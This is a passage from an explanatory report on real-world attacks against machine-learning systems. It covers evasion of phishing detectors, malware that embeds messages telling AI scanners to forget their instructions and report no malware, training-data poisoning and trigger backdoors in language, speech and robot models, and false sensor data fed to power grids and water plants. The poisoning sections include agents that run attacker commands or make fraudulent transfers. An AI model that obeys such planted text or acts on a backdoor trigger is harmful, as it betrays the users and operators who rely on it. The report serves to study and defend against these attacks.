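| Phishpedia | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| Involution | 84.8% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| PhishIntention | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% |
| VisualPhishNet | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| EMD | 31.3% | 30.3% | 26.4% |
| PhishZoo | 86.4% | 86.3% | 93.9% |

PhishZoo catches the most phishing overall, but it flags genuine pages even more often, so its warnings don't help users identify phishing. Phishpedia looks for logos and does well on brands it knows. Subtracting those brands from the total leaves 139,159 pages, of which it caught only 43,417 (31%). A criminal can therefore usually evade it by imitating a brand it doesn't know, without altering any pixels.

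Phishpedia also missed some phishing pages because its logos were out of date. With the original collection, it caught 74.5% of the pages that imitated known brands, and adding newer logos raised this to 88.0%. A filter's owner can make this repair without new theory, although a longer list of logos takes more time to search.

Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 of the failures by hand. Some pages had no logo or showed it in another colour, and one had Facebook's name in capitals. Others left out the login form, which PhishIntention checks for before raising an alarm. The team also added optimised, barely visible changes to logos. These could fool the logo-based detectors and transferred from one detector to another.

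These results are better evidence about the detectors than about the criminals' intentions. The pages date from 2021 to 2023, and the phishers were probably not trying to evade these research detectors. A commercial filter also has other layers, such as lists of known phishing addresses.

Some phishing gets past those layers too. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, examines messages that passed every filter at five companies over ten months and were then reported by employees. To analyse them, the researchers had to build a tool that could overcome cloaking, in which a site shows its phishing page to likely victims and something harmless to scanners. The quality of the model does not matter against cloaking, because the model never receives the phishing page.

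### Notes addressed to the scanner

Security companies have begun to use language models to read suspicious code, and some malware authors have responded with prompt injection. In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* described a program, named Skynet by its author, that contained a message telling any AI to forget its instructions and report finding no malware. Check Point tested it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis without following the message.

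Skynet appears to be unfinished. It set up resources that it never used and printed the data it collected on the infected computer's screen instead of sending it anywhere. An anonymous user uploaded it to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, and Check Point Research knew of no victims. Its author may have been experimenting or joking.

A second attack did more harm. Koi Security, a company that checks software packages, found a fake version of a popular programming tool on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. When a developer installed it, the package sent passwords and access keys from the computer to the attacker. It also contained a sentence saying that the code was legitimate and tested. The program never used this sentence, so it was presumably meant for an AI scanner.

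Koi Security doesn't know whether the sentence ever fooled a scanner. Koi's own scanner looks for attempts to influence AI, and it flagged the package because of the sentence. This is a general weakness of the method, since legitimate programs rarely contain such assurances and a conventional filter can search for them.

The package had been downloaded 18,988 times by December 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), though some downloads may have been automatic copies. It stayed available because of ordinary neglect. A security project had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm did not remove the package. The attacker then published new versions, while the vulnerability databases still listed only the old one. Changing the version number helped the attacker more than the message to the AI is known to have done.

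### Are simple tricks adversarial examples too?

One objection to the claim that criminals don't use adversarial machine learning is that it defines the subject too narrowly. An adversarial example doesn't have to be computed, so a phisher who blurs a logo to get past a detector has made one. Yuan and colleagues call the 100 pages adversarial and take them as a sign that attackers are turning to such techniques. Giovanni Apruzzese co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is mostly about what to count as adversarial.

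The objection is right about the definition, but the definition is hard to apply because it depends on intent. A logo may be blurry because the phisher wanted to confuse the software, or because he copied a small picture and enlarged it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that only the attacker could say which. It seems unlikely that all 100 pages were accidents, given how much phishers gain by evading filters, but nobody can say what share were deliberate.

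A phishing page that uses crude tricks to get past a filter must still fool a person. In a study with 470 participants, Yuan and colleagues found that people recognised such pages as phishing more often than they recognised ordinary phishing pages. Invisible, optimised changes would avoid this problem, so criminals may have a reason to use them.

But simpler changes can evade detection too. The same team got phishing pages past its own detector with four kinds of changes, and only typing errors clearly made the pages easier for people to recognise as phishing. When a page had small images added at the bottom, participants identified it as phishing 58% of the time if the images were visible at once, and 27% if they had to scroll down to see them. These participants knew that the study was about phishing, so real users would probably do worse. Draganovic and colleagues did not tell their 126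 participants what the study was about, and some real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector deceived almost all of them, including IT experts.

Attackers who optimise adversarial examples may also be solving the wrong problem. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a post quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that a criminal's main expense is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than computing an adversarial example. If the attacks are too similar, a defender who catches one can block the rest.

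Attackers therefore do evade these filters in the wild, but evasion guided by a model's gradients remains academic. Recent papers have not changed this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detection software, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of any concrete evidence that attackers use gradients, rather than reporting a new search for cases. It adds that outsiders can't normally inspect or query such software.

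*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, but acknowledges that a real attacker might do without them. The attacker could instead make random changes, keep whichever worked best and repeat. This would take more attempts but require no knowledge of the model's internals. An investigator who later found the file might not be able to tell which method produced it.

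## Corrupted training data and planted triggers

Phishers usually take a filter as they find it and change what they send through it. An attacker who can influence the training data can change the filter instead, or any other model that learns from that data. The attacker may want to make the model worse at everything, to change its answer on one subject, or to plant a backdoor that waits for a trigger. Each aim requires a different kind of access:

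| Aim | What the attacker must control | Effect on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Lower general quality | A sizeable share of the training data or its labels | Worse answers everywhere, which routine tests should reveal |
| Change one answer | A few examples on that subject, such as web pages or captioned pictures | Little or none on other subjects |
| Plant a backdoor | A few examples containing the trigger, a supplier's training process, or the model file that a customer downloads | Little or none until the trigger appears |

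Large models are hard to spoil in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and compared them with models trained on clean text. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. The relative increase Δ roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model and the length of training. If a were 1, the same number of bad documents would do only a tenth of the damage in a dataset ten times as large. A vandal therefore has to keep up with the growth of the whole dataset. Attacks on a single answer or a trigger need far less material, so the main question for the attacker is how to get it into the dataset.

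### Sixty dollars for a piece of a dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found two cheap ways to corrupt training data. One used expired web domains. The makers of large picture collections such as LAION-400M often publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures themselves. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture under the old caption. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

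To check that people still used these lists, the researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, made a model misidentify a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter reject a particular picture as indecent worked more than 90% of the time.

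The other method used Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever is on a page when the snapshot program copies it. The program copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and make an edit shortly before. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of such edits to the English Wikipedia would get into the snapshot, with estimates from 0.95% to 25.3% for the other languages they examined. They made no edits themselves, and they expected account bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

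They also looked for signs that someone had already used the domain method, by searching for domains with both a new owner and changed pictures. In one collection, the only match belonged to a speculator whose site answered every request with an advertisement. They found no matches in LAION-400M.

Some of these openings have since closed. Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each picture, a value that changes if anyone alters the file. But checking the hashes also rejects pictures with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hashes. A developer who required a match would lose the other 1.8 million, mostly because somebody had resized or re-encoded them.

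Wikipedia is also a small target, supplying only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training collection, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). That study examines a broader route, in which an attacker adds text to web pages that other people own. The text then has to survive the filters developers use to remove junk. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* as evidence that such text can survive them.

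### Why a fixed count matters

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that an attacker does not need to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, as researchers used to assume. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

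With 250 such documents in the training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The documents averaged about 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words) each, so the 250 contained about 420,000 in total. The table compares the 250 documents with the number that would make up 0.1% of the training text.

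| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Documents in 0.1% of the text | Documents that were enough | Their share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 250 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 250 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 250 | 0.00016% |

One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, but publishing 155,000 that all pass filtering would take far more work. If the number of pages needed stays fixed, the attack also gets easier as datasets grow, because a developer who collects more of the web includes more sites where a stranger can publish.

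The count probably stays fixed because the trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so adding clean text does not contradict the 250 documents and barely dilutes their effect. By contrast, every clean page helps to correct damage to the model's general quality. The same reasoning suggests that changing a model's output on a well-known subject should take much more poisoned text, since thousands of accurate pages already cover it.

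The planted behaviour was close to harmless, since the trigger only made the model produce nonsense, which gives an attacker almost nothing to sell. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether it would survive post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a model that only continues text into a helpful assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger that switched the model's output from English to German grew weaker as the model trained on more clean text. The largest model they tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones.

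The team did plant a more harmful behavior during fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on selected examples. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests complied when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But this attack requires access to a company's own fine-tuning data, which is usually private and which an attacker can't reach just by publishing a web page.

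### From gibberish to a command

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned web text could make a model take a harmful action. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. Only the first stage of training included poisoned text. It was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website when the trigger appeared.

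One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's machines. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A success rate of about 8% per try would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure. Even that rate might satisfy an attacker, since one success gives him control of a machine.

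The other trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. It worked on only 10.5% of requests with the largest model. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, it worked on 1.4%. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably made models produce gibberish in the 2025 study. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but planting a harmful action that survives post-training seems to require far more poisoned data than planting gibberish does. At the 0.1% rate, the attacker would have needed about 500,000 documents.

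All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not test whether the fixed count holds for harmful commands. It does show that post-training on clean data can't be relied on to remove a backdoor. Poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact, in the style of technical documentation, worked much better than imitation conversations that demonstrated it (92.7% against 3.2% for the file-path trigger). This makes filtering harder, because such documents look like ordinary prose.

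As with prompt injection, limits on what the agent can do help even if nobody ever discovers the backdoor.

### A voice that sets off the backdoor

An attacker who works for a supplier, or has broken into one, can train the backdoor in directly instead of hoping that a web page gets through the filters. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues did this to speech models in *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the research behind the news story about a rigged speech model that outputs a request for $5,000. They used one person's natural voice as the trigger. They first trained a model to tell speakers apart, then trained it to give false transcripts for one of them. Two minutes of real recordings of the target, plus 18 minutes of cloned speech, were enough.

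In the simplest test, the model was supposed to replace everything the target said with a fixed phrase. When the target was the actress Judi Dench, Whisper-medium, an open transcription model from OpenAI, did this on 90.2% of new recordings, and NVIDIA's Parakeet did it on 97.0%. For four other actors, Whisper's average rates were between 50% and 68%. Telephone-quality audio reduced Dench's rate to 53.2%.

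In the bank-transfer test, Whisper passed its transcripts to an AI agent in a simulated bank. It added a payment instruction to the transcripts of 93.2% of Dench's recordings. Claude Opus, acting as the agent, then made the transfer in 82.3% of the cases tested, and Claude Haiku did so in 47.9%. Multiplying the rates for the two stages implies a transfer for about 77% of her recordings with Opus and 45% with Haiku. Little distinguished the instruction from a genuine one, because it reached the agent as part of the user's own request.

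The backdoor was sometimes poorly hidden. Two versions of a more general speech model, Qwen2.5-Omni, produced the fixed phrase for 19% and 26% of recordings of other people in one standard collection. Whisper did not, but its error rate on the same collection rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a careful customer might notice. Further training on clean recordings almost eliminated the backdoor in Whisper, even when none contained the target's voice. This worked less reliably with Qwen, where training on one clean collection reduced the backdoor's average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

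### A word that makes a robot pick up a knife

A supplier could also plant a trigger in a robot. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on language models that turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of actions. Many robots can share one large model on a server, with a small set of extra trained numbers that adapts it to a kitchen or a warehouse. The attack corrupts only the extra numbers, so someone inspecting the large model would find nothing wrong.

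With two made-up trigger words, the attack produced the harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of tests on seven models. With 20 triggers in one model, even the weakest worked 98.1% of the time. The team had to choose the words by optimisation, because when they picked 20 by hand, the model also treated many ordinary words as triggers. Random words then set off the harmful plan up to 40.3% of the time, compared with at most 1.6% when the triggers were optimised. Without a trigger, the corrupted planners completed simulated household tasks about as often as clean ones.

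In a laboratory demonstration, the team asked a robot arm on a mobile base to serve an apple and added a nonsense trigger word to the request. The resulting plan was to put a toy apple on a board, pick up a toy knife and cut a toy hand. This shows that a real robot can carry out such a plan, but an attacker still has to get the trigger word into the robot's instructions. An attacker in the same room could do the harm directly, so the attack makes more sense against a robot that takes orders remotely or reads them from messages that strangers can send.

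One proposed defence, *PROTEA* (2026), has a second language model judge each step of the plan before the robot carries it out, so it can catch a harmful plan even when the trigger is unknown. Its benefit varies. Antipov (2026), in *Одно бессмысленное слово — и робот берётся за нож*, reports that GPT-4o-mini caught 94% of harmful plans without PROTEA and 92.4% with it. The share of its warnings that were correct also fell, from 90.2% to 80.7%.

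### What people do outside the laboratory

There is no well-documented public case of a criminal using a learned backdoor against a victim. But people other than researchers do try to influence training data, and some put malicious code in model files.

The largest known effort is probably the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites are awkward to use and have few visitors, so the non-profit suspected that they were really meant for the software that collects text for chatbots.

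The evidence that this works is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. That August, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in which four chatbots repeated false claims in only 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%. NewsGuard deliberately tried to draw out false claims with some of its questions, which explains part of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots mainly cite these sites when reliable ones have published little on a subject.

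Neither result shows that the articles changed a model during training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a chatbot can repeat an article that was never in its training data. The difference matters because a chatbot's operator can block a website from search results in a day but may have to retrain a model to remove what it has learned. Companies that insert mentions of themselves into an assistant's stored memory don't change the model either.

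Malicious model files are better documented, but most of them, like those found on Hugging Face in early 2024, contain conventional malware. JFrog, a security company that reported many of those files, described one that gave an outsider control of the user's computer. The file connected to an address on a Korean research network, so JFrog thought researchers might have made it. In February 2025 another company, ReversingLabs, found two models on Hugging Face whose damaged files contained malicious code that the site's scanner had not flagged. Such code is more useful to a thief than a learned backdoor because it can steal passwords without waiting for a trigger. Safer file formats that store only numbers block this code, but they would preserve a learned backdoor.

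Some artists poison their own pictures to discourage companies from training models on them without permission. Nightshade, a free tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, makes small changes to pictures so that a model trained on altered pictures of dogs learns to associate the word "dog" with cats. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt how an image generator depicts one subject, because even a huge collection has relatively few pictures of any one thing. People downloaded the tool 250,000 times in its first five days. No company has publicly reported a model spoiled by it, and in 2025 other researchers presented LightShed, a program that detects and removes the changes. Nightshade may still discourage companies if cleaning the pictures costs more than buying a licence.

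### Why a planted trigger would be hard to find

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has too many possibilities to try. If the trigger is two tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion possible pairs, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take 116 days. Each extra token makes the search 100,000 times longer. The tester must also recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but difficult if it leaves a "not" out of a transcript.

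Letting a model write freely doesn't help much in finding a planted behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers planted an obsession with Harry Potter in a model and collected 512 samples of its writing, only one of which had anything to do with the obsession.

Specialised scanners do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 models with planted fixed responses and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. Even at a rate of 1%, if 10 of the 100,000 models in a large repository had backdoors, the scanner would flag about 9 of them along with about 1,000 clean models.

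Attackers can also adapt to detection methods. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the stored numbers of small models in 14 of 14 ordinary cases, without running the models. When the attacker changed which parts of the model to train and filled the rest with noise, the method found the trigger in none of 16 cases, and the backdoor worked as well as before. A backdoor can also share components with the model's normal functions, so an engineer may not be able to remove it without affecting them. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied triggers that switch a model's output to another language, in models of up to 24 billion parameters. The triggers relied partly on components the models normally use to choose a language. The researchers hope this overlap will help defenders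 know where to look.

Even if a company confirmed that its model had a backdoor, it might never find out who planted it. If it caught the model doing something harmful after an odd phrase, it would first have to rule out an accident, since models make strange mistakes anyway and could learn an odd association from repeated junk on the web. It would then have to find a few hundred poisoned documents among billions, and it may not have kept a copy of everything it collected. The documents might lead to an anonymous account, or to a domain that has since changed owners. If the model came from a supplier, the supplier could be the culprit or another victim, perhaps because it unknowingly downloaded a poisoned dataset.

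## False readings fed to power grids and factories

Power grid operators cannot see most of the grid directly, so they rely on meters at substations and on software that estimates the state of the whole network from their readings. Someone who alters the readings can mislead the operators about that state. Researchers call this attack false data injection. Factories and waterworks depend on sensors in the same way.

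### Errors that agree with one another

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, set out in full an attack that they had first presented in 2009. A grid has more meters than it strictly needs, so software can check the readings against one another. In the simplified model that the attack targets,

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the list of quantities the operators want to know, and e is the meters' error. H is a table of numbers that describes how each reading depends on those quantities. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, calculates what the meters should then show, and raises an alarm if the total mismatch, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold.

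The attacker chooses a false change c in the estimated quantities and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate shifts by c, so the readings the software calculates from it also shift by Hc. The mismatch between the calculated and received readings therefore stays the same, however large c is.

Suppose three meters measure one quantity, a second quantity, and the first minus the second, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). If the true values are 0.5 and 0.2, the meters show 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. For c = (0.1, 0), the false addition is (0.1, 0, 0.1), and the readings become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. They still agree, because 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the software accepts a wrong value for the first quantity. If the attacker had altered only the first meter, the readings would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, which no pair of values fits, and the best estimate would leave a mismatch of about 0.06.

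On a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, the attacker usually had to alter only 10 to put a chosen error into the estimate of one quantity. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that those 10 would be hard to reach, since many meters are in guarded substations. The attacker also needs the current version of H, the matrix that relates the grid's state to its meter readings. H changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centre has it.

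Engineers calculate H from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines, so this estimator is not a learned model. But many learned detectors also predict what the readings should be and raise an alarm if the readings they receive differ too much. They rely on patterns learned from past data instead of H, and the attacker again needs false readings that agree with one another.

### Hiding an attack on a water network

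Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tried to hide attacks on water-distribution systems from a learned detector. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. A network that has learned only from normal readings reproduces unusual ones badly. The detector therefore calculates

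ε = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − vᵢ)²

where rᵢ is a sensor's reading, vᵢ is the network's reproduction of it and n is the number of sensors. It raises an alarm if ε stays too high for a while.

Erba and colleagues assume that the attacker is already inside the plant's network, is disturbing the pumps or valves, and can alter readings on their way to the control room. They compared three ways of hiding the disturbance. The attacker could replay old readings, optimise false ones with full knowledge of the detector, or train an autoencoder to make abnormal readings look normal without knowing the detector's details. The table shows the share of the attack period that the detector flagged, on a simulated water network and on WADI, a testbed in Singapore with real tanks and pumps.

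| Method | Simulation, all sensors | WADI, all sensors | Simulation, one controller's sensors | WADI, one controller's sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 60% | 68% | 60% | 68% |
| Replay | 0% | 7% | 36% | 64% |
| Optimised readings | 14% | 7% | 34% | 12% |
| Attacker's own autoencoder | 14% | 31% | 34% | 36% |

An attacker who controls every sensor can replay old data, which takes no computation. On WADI, replay hardly helps an attacker who controls only one controller's sensors, because old readings from one part of the plant may not fit live readings from the rest. A tank might appear to fill while the meter on its inlet shows no flow. Optimising the readings solves this problem, and altering 4 of the 82 readings was enough to reduce detection to 12%.

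Erba and colleagues state that replay backfires unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings. Their figures don't support this as a general rule, since replaying one controller's sensors cut detection from 60% to 36% in the simulation.

They also ran the detector live on WADI and disturbed the process in five ways. It detected four of the five disturbances when they were not concealed, and none when either of the two newer methods was used to conceal them. But the team gave the attacker control of every sensor and only simulated the interception of the readings. The trial shows that the calculations are fast enough for live use, but it did not test whether an outsider could gain the access needed to use them.

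### A few degrees in the weather data

Grid operators decide a day ahead which power stations to run, so they need a forecast of demand. Demand depends on temperature, and the temperatures mostly come from an outside weather service. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, studied an attacker who can alter those temperatures but does not know the forecasting model. He can train a surrogate on past data, or he can query the real model with a temperature slightly raised and slightly lowered:

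slope ≈ [f(x + δ) − f(x − δ)] / 2δ

Here f is the forecast, x is the temperature and δ is a small change. The attacker uses the slope to work out which way to move each temperature.

Chen and colleagues used Swiss demand data from 2015 to 2017. Their three neural networks normally had an average error of 1.5% to 1.7%. When the attacker could change each temperature by up to 4°F (2.2°C), the error rose to between 9% and 13%. In the surrogate attack, the surrogate learned from the same data as the target, an advantage that a real attacker might lack.

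The researchers then simulated a power system with seven generators. When the attacker lowered the forecast, the operator scheduled too few generators and had to cut off power to some customers on 27% of days with the surrogate attack and 31% with the query attack. These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because the forecasts could be more than 1,000 megawatts too low, while the simulated operator kept a reserve of only 3% and could use only the generators it had scheduled the day before. A real operator would probably notice the shortfall during the morning and start another power station or import electricity.

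The access this attack requires is more realistic than in the other studies. Chen, Tan and colleagues argue in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), a follow-up on two standard test grids, that temperatures are easier to alter than the grid's own measurements because they come from outside. Later studies apply the idea to restoring power after a blackout (*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, 2025) and to the price forecasts that factories rely on to schedule their electricity use (*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, 2026). An attacker could also start with the weather observations from which forecasts are made. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) shows that corrupting them can change the extreme-weather forecasts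 of AI models such as Google DeepMind's GenCast. None of these studies altered a forecast that a grid operator was using.

### Detectors that miss attacks anyway

Learned detectors may do so badly on a real plant that an attacker has little need to deceive them. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely added the same kinds of disturbance to both sets of data and allowed each detector a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With a reading every 30 seconds, that is about three false alarms a day:

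2,880 × 0.001 ≈ 2.9

On the simulator, the better of two neural detectors flagged 90% or more of the disturbed readings for two of the seven disturbances. On the real plant, it flagged at most 12% for any of the nine disturbances. Older statistical methods did much better, and the best flagged essentially every disturbed reading for seven of the nine.

A detector can reveal an attack even if it flags few of the readings. If it flags 10% of them during an hour-long disturbance, it raises 12 alarms. But when Blakely replaced live readings with earlier ones, every family of detectors flagged 0% on both the plant and the simulator, probably because both ran steadily and old readings looked much like current ones.

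Blakely did not optimise the disturbances against the detectors or run them live. *Baiting AI* (2026) pitted an attacker that learns by trial and error against AI detectors, but in a test environment. Neither study attacked a commercial detector at a working plant. Researchers have paid much less attention to poisoning industrial detectors than to evading them, according to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026).

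### What intruders did in Ukraine and Poland

Russian hackers have caused three confirmed power cuts in Ukraine, in 2015, 2016 and 2022, according to Tomlinson's *Cyber attackers shut off power in Ukraine again*. In 2015 the intruders opened circuit breakers through the operators' control systems, and in 2016 they used malware to send the commands. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) lists other damage from those two attacks, such as disabled backup power supplies and wiped control systems.

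The security company Mandiant investigated the 2022 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, may have had access to a substation control system for up to three months. On 10 October it used a program that came with the control software, probably to send commands that opened the breakers. The software was an outdated version that accepted such commands by default. The power went out as missile strikes began on Ukrainian cities, including the victim's.

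On 29 December 2025, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, explains that the intruders logged in to control equipment with default passwords, then loaded corrupted software or deleted files. The grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. On the same day, the intruders tried to erase data at a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, but security software on its computers blocked the attempt.

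The attackers did more at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how they got in from a wind farm, through a private mobile network and a controller that still had its default password. They stopped the plant's controllers and locked them with a new password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The staff reset the controllers and restored the programs from backups, and no customer lost heat.

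Investigators disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed to a different group.

False sensor readings would have helped these intruders very little. They wanted sudden damage, which CERT Polska compares to arson, and a power cut is obvious. At the smaller Polish plant, they had some concealment anyway, because contractors were working there and the company first blamed a mistake by the contractors' engineers. At the larger plant, deceiving the security software, which may have used a learned model, would have helped, but that would have required disguising a malicious program rather than altering a sensor reading.

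### From the sensors to the controls

An intruder who can alter many readings can often control the equipment too. In Erba and colleagues' study, the intruder is already manipulating the pumps and valves before hiding anything. The attack on grid meters requires a current description of the grid, and an intruder who stole it from the control centre might also be able to send commands from there. A false reading does harm only if a person or a program reacts to it wrongly, whereas a command to open a breaker works at once. Attackers generally take the easier route, which here is often to control the equipment directly.

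The weather attack is a partial exception. Someone who can tamper with a temperature feed may have no way to reach a breaker, so distorting the forecast could be their best option. But the attacker would have to wait a day for an uncertain result, and the operator could prevent much of the harm by comparing the temperatures with those from a second service.

### Sabotage that has to stay hidden

Concealment is worth much more to an attacker who wants to do damage slowly. Suppose that wearing out a machine takes 180 days and that the staff have a 1% chance of noticing on each day. The chance that the sabotage stays hidden throughout is

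0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 16%

If false readings halve the daily chance of discovery, this rises to about 41%. An intruder who only wants to cut the power for an evening gains much less from them, because he has to stay hidden only until he acts.

Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, was a slow attack. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses what the malware's creators were trying to achieve. According to MacSurfer's summary of Langner's findings, the first version recorded 21 seconds of readings before putting destructive stress on the centrifuges' rotors. It then replayed the recording in a loop, so the engineers saw false readings.

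The saboteurs behind Stuxnet did falsify readings, but their replay deceived people, not a learned model. A short program that looks for exact repeats could catch a 21-second loop, which repeats about 171 times an hour, because real sensor readings are never so regular. The attacker could respond by recording and replaying a whole day of readings. Replay got past all the detector families in Blakely's test, so an attacker who controls every reading may never need a more sophisticated method.

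Optimised readings would help a saboteur who controls only some of a plant's sensors, if a detector compares their readings with the rest. There is no well-documented public case of this. It would require a patient, well-funded attacker, probably a state, and a plant that relies on such a detector. Erba and colleagues note that sensors could authenticate their readings, which would stop an attacker from changing them on the way to the control room but would somewhat hamper normal operation. The attacker could still alter them on the computer that runs the detector. A plant can guard against that by having staff read a few gauges in person that are not connected to the network.

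## Why most attackers choose other methods

The intruders in Ukraine and Poland used simple methods, as did the phishers, the identity thieves and the man with the cones in Denver. Most known attackers want money, and a short calculation explains much of what they do.

### What an attack has to earn

An attack pays if

N × (p × G − C) > F + E

where N is the number of targets, p is the share of them on which the attack works, G is the gain from each success, and C is the cost per target, which the attacker pays whether or not he succeeds. F is what he spends before the first target, for example on equipment and practice. E is the expected penalty, meaning the chance of being caught multiplied by what that would cost him. Even if the attack pays, he should choose it only if nothing else he could do with the same time and money pays better.

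The table compares three attacks, using invented figures and a gain of 200 for each success.

| | Weak attack | Strong attack | Bulk phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per target | 7% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Average gain per target | 14 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Cost per target | 50 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Profit per target | −36 | 50 | 0.15 |
| Fixed cost | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Targets needed to break even | No number is enough | 400 | About 6,700 |

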